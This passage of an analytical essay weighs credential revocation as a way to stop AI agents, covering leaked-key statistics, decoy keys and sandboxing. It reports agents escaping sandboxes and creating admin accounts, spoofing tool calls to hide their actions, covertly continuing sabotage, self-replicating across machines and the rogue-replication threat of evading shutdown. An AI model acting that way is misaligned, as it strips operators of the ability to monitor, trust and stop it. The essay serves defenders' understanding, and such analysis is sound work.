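The top row comes from Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*. The study stopped after a month, so it can't support the "never" in the title, but it found that owners who revoked a key usually did so within three days.

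Warnings seem to help. After Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of keys they had found on websites, half of the keys disappeared from the pages within two weeks, compared with only about 10% in a month before the warnings. Owners revoked only 26% of the keys in the same two weeks. They revoked 55% of the AWS keys but only one Telegram key.

More than half of the 9,746 emails to owners bounced. The researchers eventually got a message to 1,729 websites, but only 70 people wrote back. Of the 53 who acknowledged the problem, 39 hadn't known about it.

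Truffle Security also warned owners, but a much larger share of the keys it found on GitLab and Bitbucket stayed valid. Its sample covered leaks from the previous 16 years, so it included many keys that owners had long ignored.

Hive Security (2026) cites a median of 94 days to fix a secret leaked on GitHub, from Verizon's annual breach report. This is much shorter than the survival rates above would imply, so the median may count only the secrets that somebody eventually fixed.

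### Why owners leave exposed keys working

Some owners wrongly think they have fixed the problem. Truffle Security found that in a third of the repositories with live secrets, the developer had replaced the key in the current version of the file. But Git, which stores the project's history, keeps the old version, so anyone who can read the repository can still retrieve the key.

Deleting the whole repository may not help either. Ayrey used public archives to reconstruct the CISA repository after it went offline. After Chen and colleagues reported hardcoded credentials in the add-ons they studied, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases, but removed credentials survived in more than 50 independent copies of the projects.

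Other owners know they should rotate the key but are afraid of breaking something. Suppose an online shop uses one payment key for its website, its accounting program and a refund tool that a contractor wrote years ago. If the shop cancels the key, all three stop working until somebody gives them the new key. If nobody remembers the refund tool, the shop may not find out it has stopped working until customers complain.

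GitGuardian describes keys built into software images, copied into several repositories and shared among teams and vendors. Many companies "do nothing" about a leaked key because that is least likely to cause an outage. The developer who leaked the key may not have permission to revoke it.

Demir and colleagues found that owners of the most popular websites revoked keys less often than owners of moderately popular ones. They suggest that these sites may use the same key in more places. Owners of the least popular sites also revoked fewer keys, perhaps because they had nobody with the time or skill to do it.

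An owner can avoid an outage by creating a new key, moving every program to it and then cancelling the old one. But the exposed key still works during the changeover, which could take days. If the owner knows that an agent is using the key, they should probably cancel it at once and accept the outage, but they have much less reason to do so if they have received only an automated email about a possible leak.

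### Access that outlasts a cancelled key

Cancelling a key doesn't always end access already obtained with it. Many services accept a key only at the start, then give the caller a session or a temporary token for later requests. Cancelling the key prevents new sessions but may leave existing ones open.

As with an agent's own tokens, the delay is longest in stateless systems, where a self-contained token usually works until it expires. Suppose an agent uses a found key at 9:55 to get a self-contained token that lasts an hour. If the owner cancels the key at 10:00, the agent still has access until 10:55, or until 21:55 if the token lasts 12 hours.

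Expiry dates can be much further away. The CISA repository contained six unexpired tokens for the agency's package service, with expiry dates from November 2026 to April 2027. Waiting for them to expire would have taken six to 11 months.

An agent can also use the remaining time to create access that doesn't expire with the token. In June, OpenAI's agents took 22 minutes to create two administrator accounts. An owner therefore has to cancel the key, end any sessions that began with it, and look for accounts or keys that the agent created during those sessions. The last step is often the slowest because the owner has to read the logs.

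### One surviving key can be enough

An agent that has collected several keys may need only one of them to work. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens on 10 July. Suppose the owners of 14 such tokens respond unusually well, so that each token has only a 10% chance of still working when an agent tries it. If the chances are independent, the agent has about a 77% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁴) of finding at least one that works.

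To bring that chance down to 10%, the owners would have to reduce each token's chance of working to about 0.75%. The survival rate that Demir and colleagues measured almost six months after their warnings was far higher, at 56%. If each of the 14 tokens had that chance of working, at least one almost certainly would.

The independence assumption is reasonable if 14 different people have to read an email and decide what to do, but wrong if one organisation can cancel all the tokens together. Hugging Face issued these tokens and hosted the dataset that exposed them, so it could have cancelled all 14 without waiting for the users. The chance that any token survived would then depend mostly on whether Hugging Face knew about the exposure.

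Agents can also collect keys issued by several companies. GitGuardian notes that, according to OpenAI's update of 28 July, the agents found exposed credentials for accounts at four public services. They used two of the accounts to support the attack and only read from the others. No single company could have revoked all of these credentials.

The risk depends on what the surviving tokens give access to, as well as how many survive. CISA had cancelled its Amazon keys by the time Ayrey tested the GitHub key, but an agent holding that one remaining key could still have changed the settings of the agency's repositories.

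### Revocation by the issuer

The company that issued a key can often cancel it much faster than the key's owner can. GitHub scans public code for its own tokens and for keys issued by partner companies, and notifies the partner when it finds one. Truffle Security found that AWS keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket, and it credits GitHub's scanning programme for the difference. Differences between the sites' users may explain part of the gap.

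Not every partner cancels an exposed key. In Risky Bulletin's *Inside CISA's disastrous secrets leak* (2026), an interview sponsored by Truffle Security, Ayrey says that OpenAI and Slack will revoke one outright, while Amazon and Google mostly won't. Cloud providers have a reason to hesitate, since cancelling a key could take down the customer's business. As a result, some of the most powerful keys may be among those that issuers are least willing to cancel.

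Fully automatic revocation can be faster than any stranger in the decoy experiments. Truffle Security set up a GitHub repository to scan each change and revoke any GitHub token it found. In a demonstration, a token stopped working 12 seconds after a developer published it, while the earliest stranger in Codatus's experiment took six minutes. Truffle's result comes from a single demonstration with one type of token, but it shows that revocation needn't take days if no person has to approve it.

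Issuers can also revoke a credential when its owner doesn't reply. In research with Google, GitGuardian found leaked private keys that matched certificates websites use to prove their identity. It sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, but the response rate was below 10%. It then contacted the issuers, and they revoked all of the certificates.

Preventing leaks would be better still. GitHub's *push protection* checks code for secrets before publication and blocks those it recognises. GitHub says that it blocks several secrets every minute, but that more than 39 million still leaked across the site in 2024. Even at ten a minute, it would block only about 5 million a year. It also tends to miss keys from new services, and GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025. Users can also turn it off, as the CISA contractor did.

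These measures mostly deal with keys that someone publishes in code. The Railway token at PocketOS was in one of the company's own files, so no public scanner would have seen it and Railway had no reason to cancel it. An agent working inside a company mostly finds keys like this one. The owners can scan for such keys, but cancelling them is harder because programs may still be using them.

An operator could also watch for keys in its agent's transcript and report each one as soon as the agent reads it. GitHub lets anyone who has a copy of a GitHub token submit it for revocation, and Truffle Security wants other services to offer the same. If they did, the operator wouldn't have to find the owner first. Revoking a key would still risk breaking a stranger's software, although GitHub emails owners to explain what it revoked and includes a link to create a replacement.

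### Decoy keys as an alarm

Operators can also use decoy keys as tripwires for agents, like those in OpenAI's plan. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) describes how Atlassian built a system to place large numbers of decoy AWS keys. A decoy gives no useful access, so the operator loses nothing if an agent takes it.

The SANS writer who posted decoy keys on GitHub received so many alerts that he turned them off. A single alert from a decoy in a private workspace is much stronger evidence that something is wrong, because no legitimate program there uses the decoy. The operator can then stop the agent and begin cancelling the real keys stored nearby, without waiting for an outside company to complain.

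An alert from a decoy key doesn't show which real keys the agent has already copied or used. An agent may also try a real key first and never touch the decoy. An operator can make an alert more likely by placing several decoys where an agent is likely to look when its login fails. But according to Truffle Security, some scanners can already recognise AWS decoys and avoid them, and an agent might learn to do the same.

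## What changes as agents become more capable

An agent that learned to recognise decoy keys would deprive its operator of a useful alarm. Other parts of the case for revocation also rely on things that agents can't yet do well. A critic of revocation could argue:

1. Revoking an agent's identity removes only the access issued under that identity.
2. As agents become more capable, they can get more access that nobody issued to them.
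3. Revocation therefore removes a smaller share of what a more capable agent can do.

Nobody disputes that an agent whose identity is revoked keeps any access it has by other means, such as credentials it found. People disagree about how much of this access more capable agents will get, and whether better defences can keep up.

### More ways to get access

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told models to break into a test server, take a login from it and install a working copy of a language model there. The copy needs the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training. Claude's weights aren't public, so the Claude models installed a Chinese model, Qwen3.5, instead of themselves.

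| Model | Released | Got the login | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. All three models got the login nearly every time, so newer models had little room to improve at that, but they did get better at using the access afterwards. The servers were easy targets, each with one simple flaw and no defences, and they stored logins where real web applications rarely do. On harder targets, newer models are also better at breaking in, since GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy and GPT-6.2 Astra always did.

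A software flaw can make a credential unnecessary. From 9 July, OpenAI's agents tried to run their own code by replacing a trusted software image stored in the company's package service. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement. If one had, revoking the agents' credentials would not have removed their code from that workload.

Large groups of agents can also preserve what one agent learns. The agent that started the main message board in July passed its research to a newer agent with the same task. Wijk and colleagues report that the newer agent sent about 10% of assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Revoking the first agent's identity after the handover would have done little to stop the project.

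Some people give agents credentials that the operator can't take back. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes secure hardware in which an agent can generate and seal its own keys so that even the person who deployed it can't extract them. People mostly do this to earn money. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts and create successor agents. A social network can still close an agent's account, but there may be no issuer who can cancel a wallet's key.

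### When a stranger runs the model

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own machine. A company that does this can still register its agents and revoke their identities. But if a stranger runs a copy to attack that company, the company has no agent identity to revoke, and the model's developer can't switch the copy off.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. Refusal training remains, but people with the weights can often undo it, and some models barely refuse to begin with. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking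 tasks in its tests.

Open-weight models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. In July 2026 AISI put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a gap of six to seven months, based on a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

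If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, people should be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

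Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus 4.6.

Researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

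Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models means the debate about restricting closed ones no longer matters. That seems too strong, because even a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare. Six months is enough for many companies to replace their exposed keys, though they may not do it, since many owners have left leaked keys working for a long time.

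Owners can still rotate their keys, no matter who runs the agent. Open-weight models are therefore a reason to rely less on agent identities and more on short-lived and bound credentials.

### Defenders can use the same models

Supporters of revocation can reply that better models also help owners find and cancel exposed keys sooner. Owners can search their own systems more freely than outsiders can, so revocation could become more effective.

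OpenAI has begun using its models to search critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has used its own to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reviewed transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found several sandbox configuration errors that models had used. None had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Fixing the problems still takes a lot of human work, and few companies could spare as many people for as long as Anthropic did. In early April its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of human and software accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. Most of the teams had met their goals by early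 summer.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers. Firefox's developers put fixes in the browser's public code before users receive the update, and a capable model can identify the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Keys are easier to fix in this respect, because replacing one doesn't tell an attacker how to get the next. A capable agent could also find the programs that depend on a key before anyone cancels it, which would give owners less reason to delay. But an agent with permission to replace all of a company's keys would have dangerous access, so the company would need to limit that agent carefully too.

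Defenders must also notice an intrusion before they can respond. Air and colleagues found that copying a model to another server took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 estimate that the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. Better models could shorten that delay, as a model sped up Hugging Face's investigation in July.

Defenders could have the advantage against an agent that relies only on keys, especially where issuers revoke leaked keys automatically. Revoking keys wouldn't stop an agent that gets in through a software flaw, so supporters have answered only part of the argument against revocation.

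### Stronger agents and stronger sandboxes

More capable agents are also harder to isolate. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent when it tried to connect to the internet from there, but the agent then got online through the package service. Researchers who study such incidents say better security controls alone won't prevent more of them, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

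Operators can test a sandbox before they rely on it. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. It recommends putting the test sandbox inside another one. A stronger model makes the test harder for the sandbox to pass, and therefore more informative. Operators can't test revocation this way, because they can't check in advance every outside key that an agent might find.

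As agents improve, limiting what they can reach has an advantage over revoking their identities, although a model that fails to escape in a test may still succeed over thousands of later runs.

### Rarer failures that do more harm

Better conduct could make up for some of the weaknesses in containment. In Anthropic's replication, its newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5. Another experiment suggests that careful training helps. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations based partly on the incidents at AISI and OpenAI, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly.

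Developers still have many flawed training environments to fix. During a roughly month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production training environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

Total harm can rise even if agents behave better. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) object in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that climbers choose the risk, while people who depend on AI are more like passengers on a plane.

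Their objection is about who bears the risk. It doesn't change how to calculate expected harm, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. If a new model misuses credentials one fifth as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm doubles.

Some measures of conduct have not improved either. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that when AISI gave Mythos Preview the start of a run in which a model was already sabotaging its task, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors. It usually did so covertly.

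An operator that needs to revoke the keys an agent found will probably look for them in the agent's transcript. But Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained *spoofed tool calls*, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The cases they saw were small and fairly obvious. A more capable agent might hide its use of a key more carefully, which would leave the operator with an incomplete list of keys to revoke.

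### An agent that keeps running

The most serious version of the problem is an agent that keeps operating after its operator tries to stop it. According to Air and colleagues, METR described this in 2024 as the *rogue replication* threat model, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, lists what such an agent would have to do: earn money, get computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when people interfered. Copies that were better at evading detection or making money would tend to outlast the others. If an agent could do all this reliably, shutting down individual servers would no longer stop it.

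Since then, developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic first listed it among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI no longer uses it to decide whether to release a model. Meanwhile, the success rate in AISI's tests of this ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that self-replicating AI could arrive soon. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less novel than it seems.

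An agent would need several things to keep running, and most of them normally involve a credential:

| Requirement | Does it depend on credentials? | What agents have done |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Usually, for a payment account or wallet | Mythos 5 looked for funds and failed. Spore.fun's agents have wallets, but people set them up to have them |
| Computing power | Usually, for a cloud account or access to somebody else's machine | Models took over weak test servers. OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face workers, but did not use them to host copies of themselves, as far as OpenAI reports |
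| Accounts | Yes, though an agent may be able to register its own | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services |
| A copy of the model | Yes for a closed model, no for one that anyone can download | Open-weight models copied themselves in tests |
| Persistence after a shutdown | Partly, because the agent must keep its access to everything above | Later agents reused access that earlier ones had left behind, but no stopped agent is known to have kept itself running |

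The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. It also said that agents couldn't yet work independently for long periods, which now looks out of date given the incidents in July. But an agent that can do long, capable work can't necessarily survive a shutdown. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents had already broken into systems and out of sandboxes, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

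The best public demonstration of replication comes from Air and colleagues. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single high-end processor. It copied itself to a second machine, and the copies spread to a third and a fourth. The machines were in four countries, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Each copy ran on its own machine and needed no outside service.

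A developer can shut down a closed model, but once an open-weight model has copied itself to other people's machines, nobody can stop all the copies from one place. The owners of those machines would have to find and remove the copies. Revocation would still help, because cloud and payment companies could close accounts that the agent used, but many organisations would have to revoke access separately.

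The demonstration also left out some of the hardest parts. Air and colleagues chose the machines, gave them suitable processors and weak security, and told the model where to find each target. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory will probably be finding vulnerable servers that can run the model.

An agent needs a reason to keep running as well as the ability. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests by the end of 2025, according to Air and colleagues. In other experiments, models tried to copy themselves after researchers told them they would be replaced or put them under pressure. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and an agent with that aim might have little reason to continue once the test ended. But developers are training agents to pursue longer tasks, and staying in operation helps with almost any long task.

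An agent inside an AI company might be able to skip several of the requirements in the table. It would already have the company's computers and models, so it wouldn't need to earn money or copy weights elsewhere. In August, Cotra (2026) predicted in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the most advanced agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation of this kind within six months. She fears that such an operation could compromise the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and eventually gain control of the company's AI development.

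This is a personal forecast, and Sourbut classes such infiltration as hypothetical, but the July incident makes one step easier to imagine. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained tokens for the cloud service that manages identities and access. OpenAI doesn't report that they used the tokens to restore revoked access. An agent with enough control over such a service might be able to restore its own access or give itself a new identity, so the operator needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on that service.
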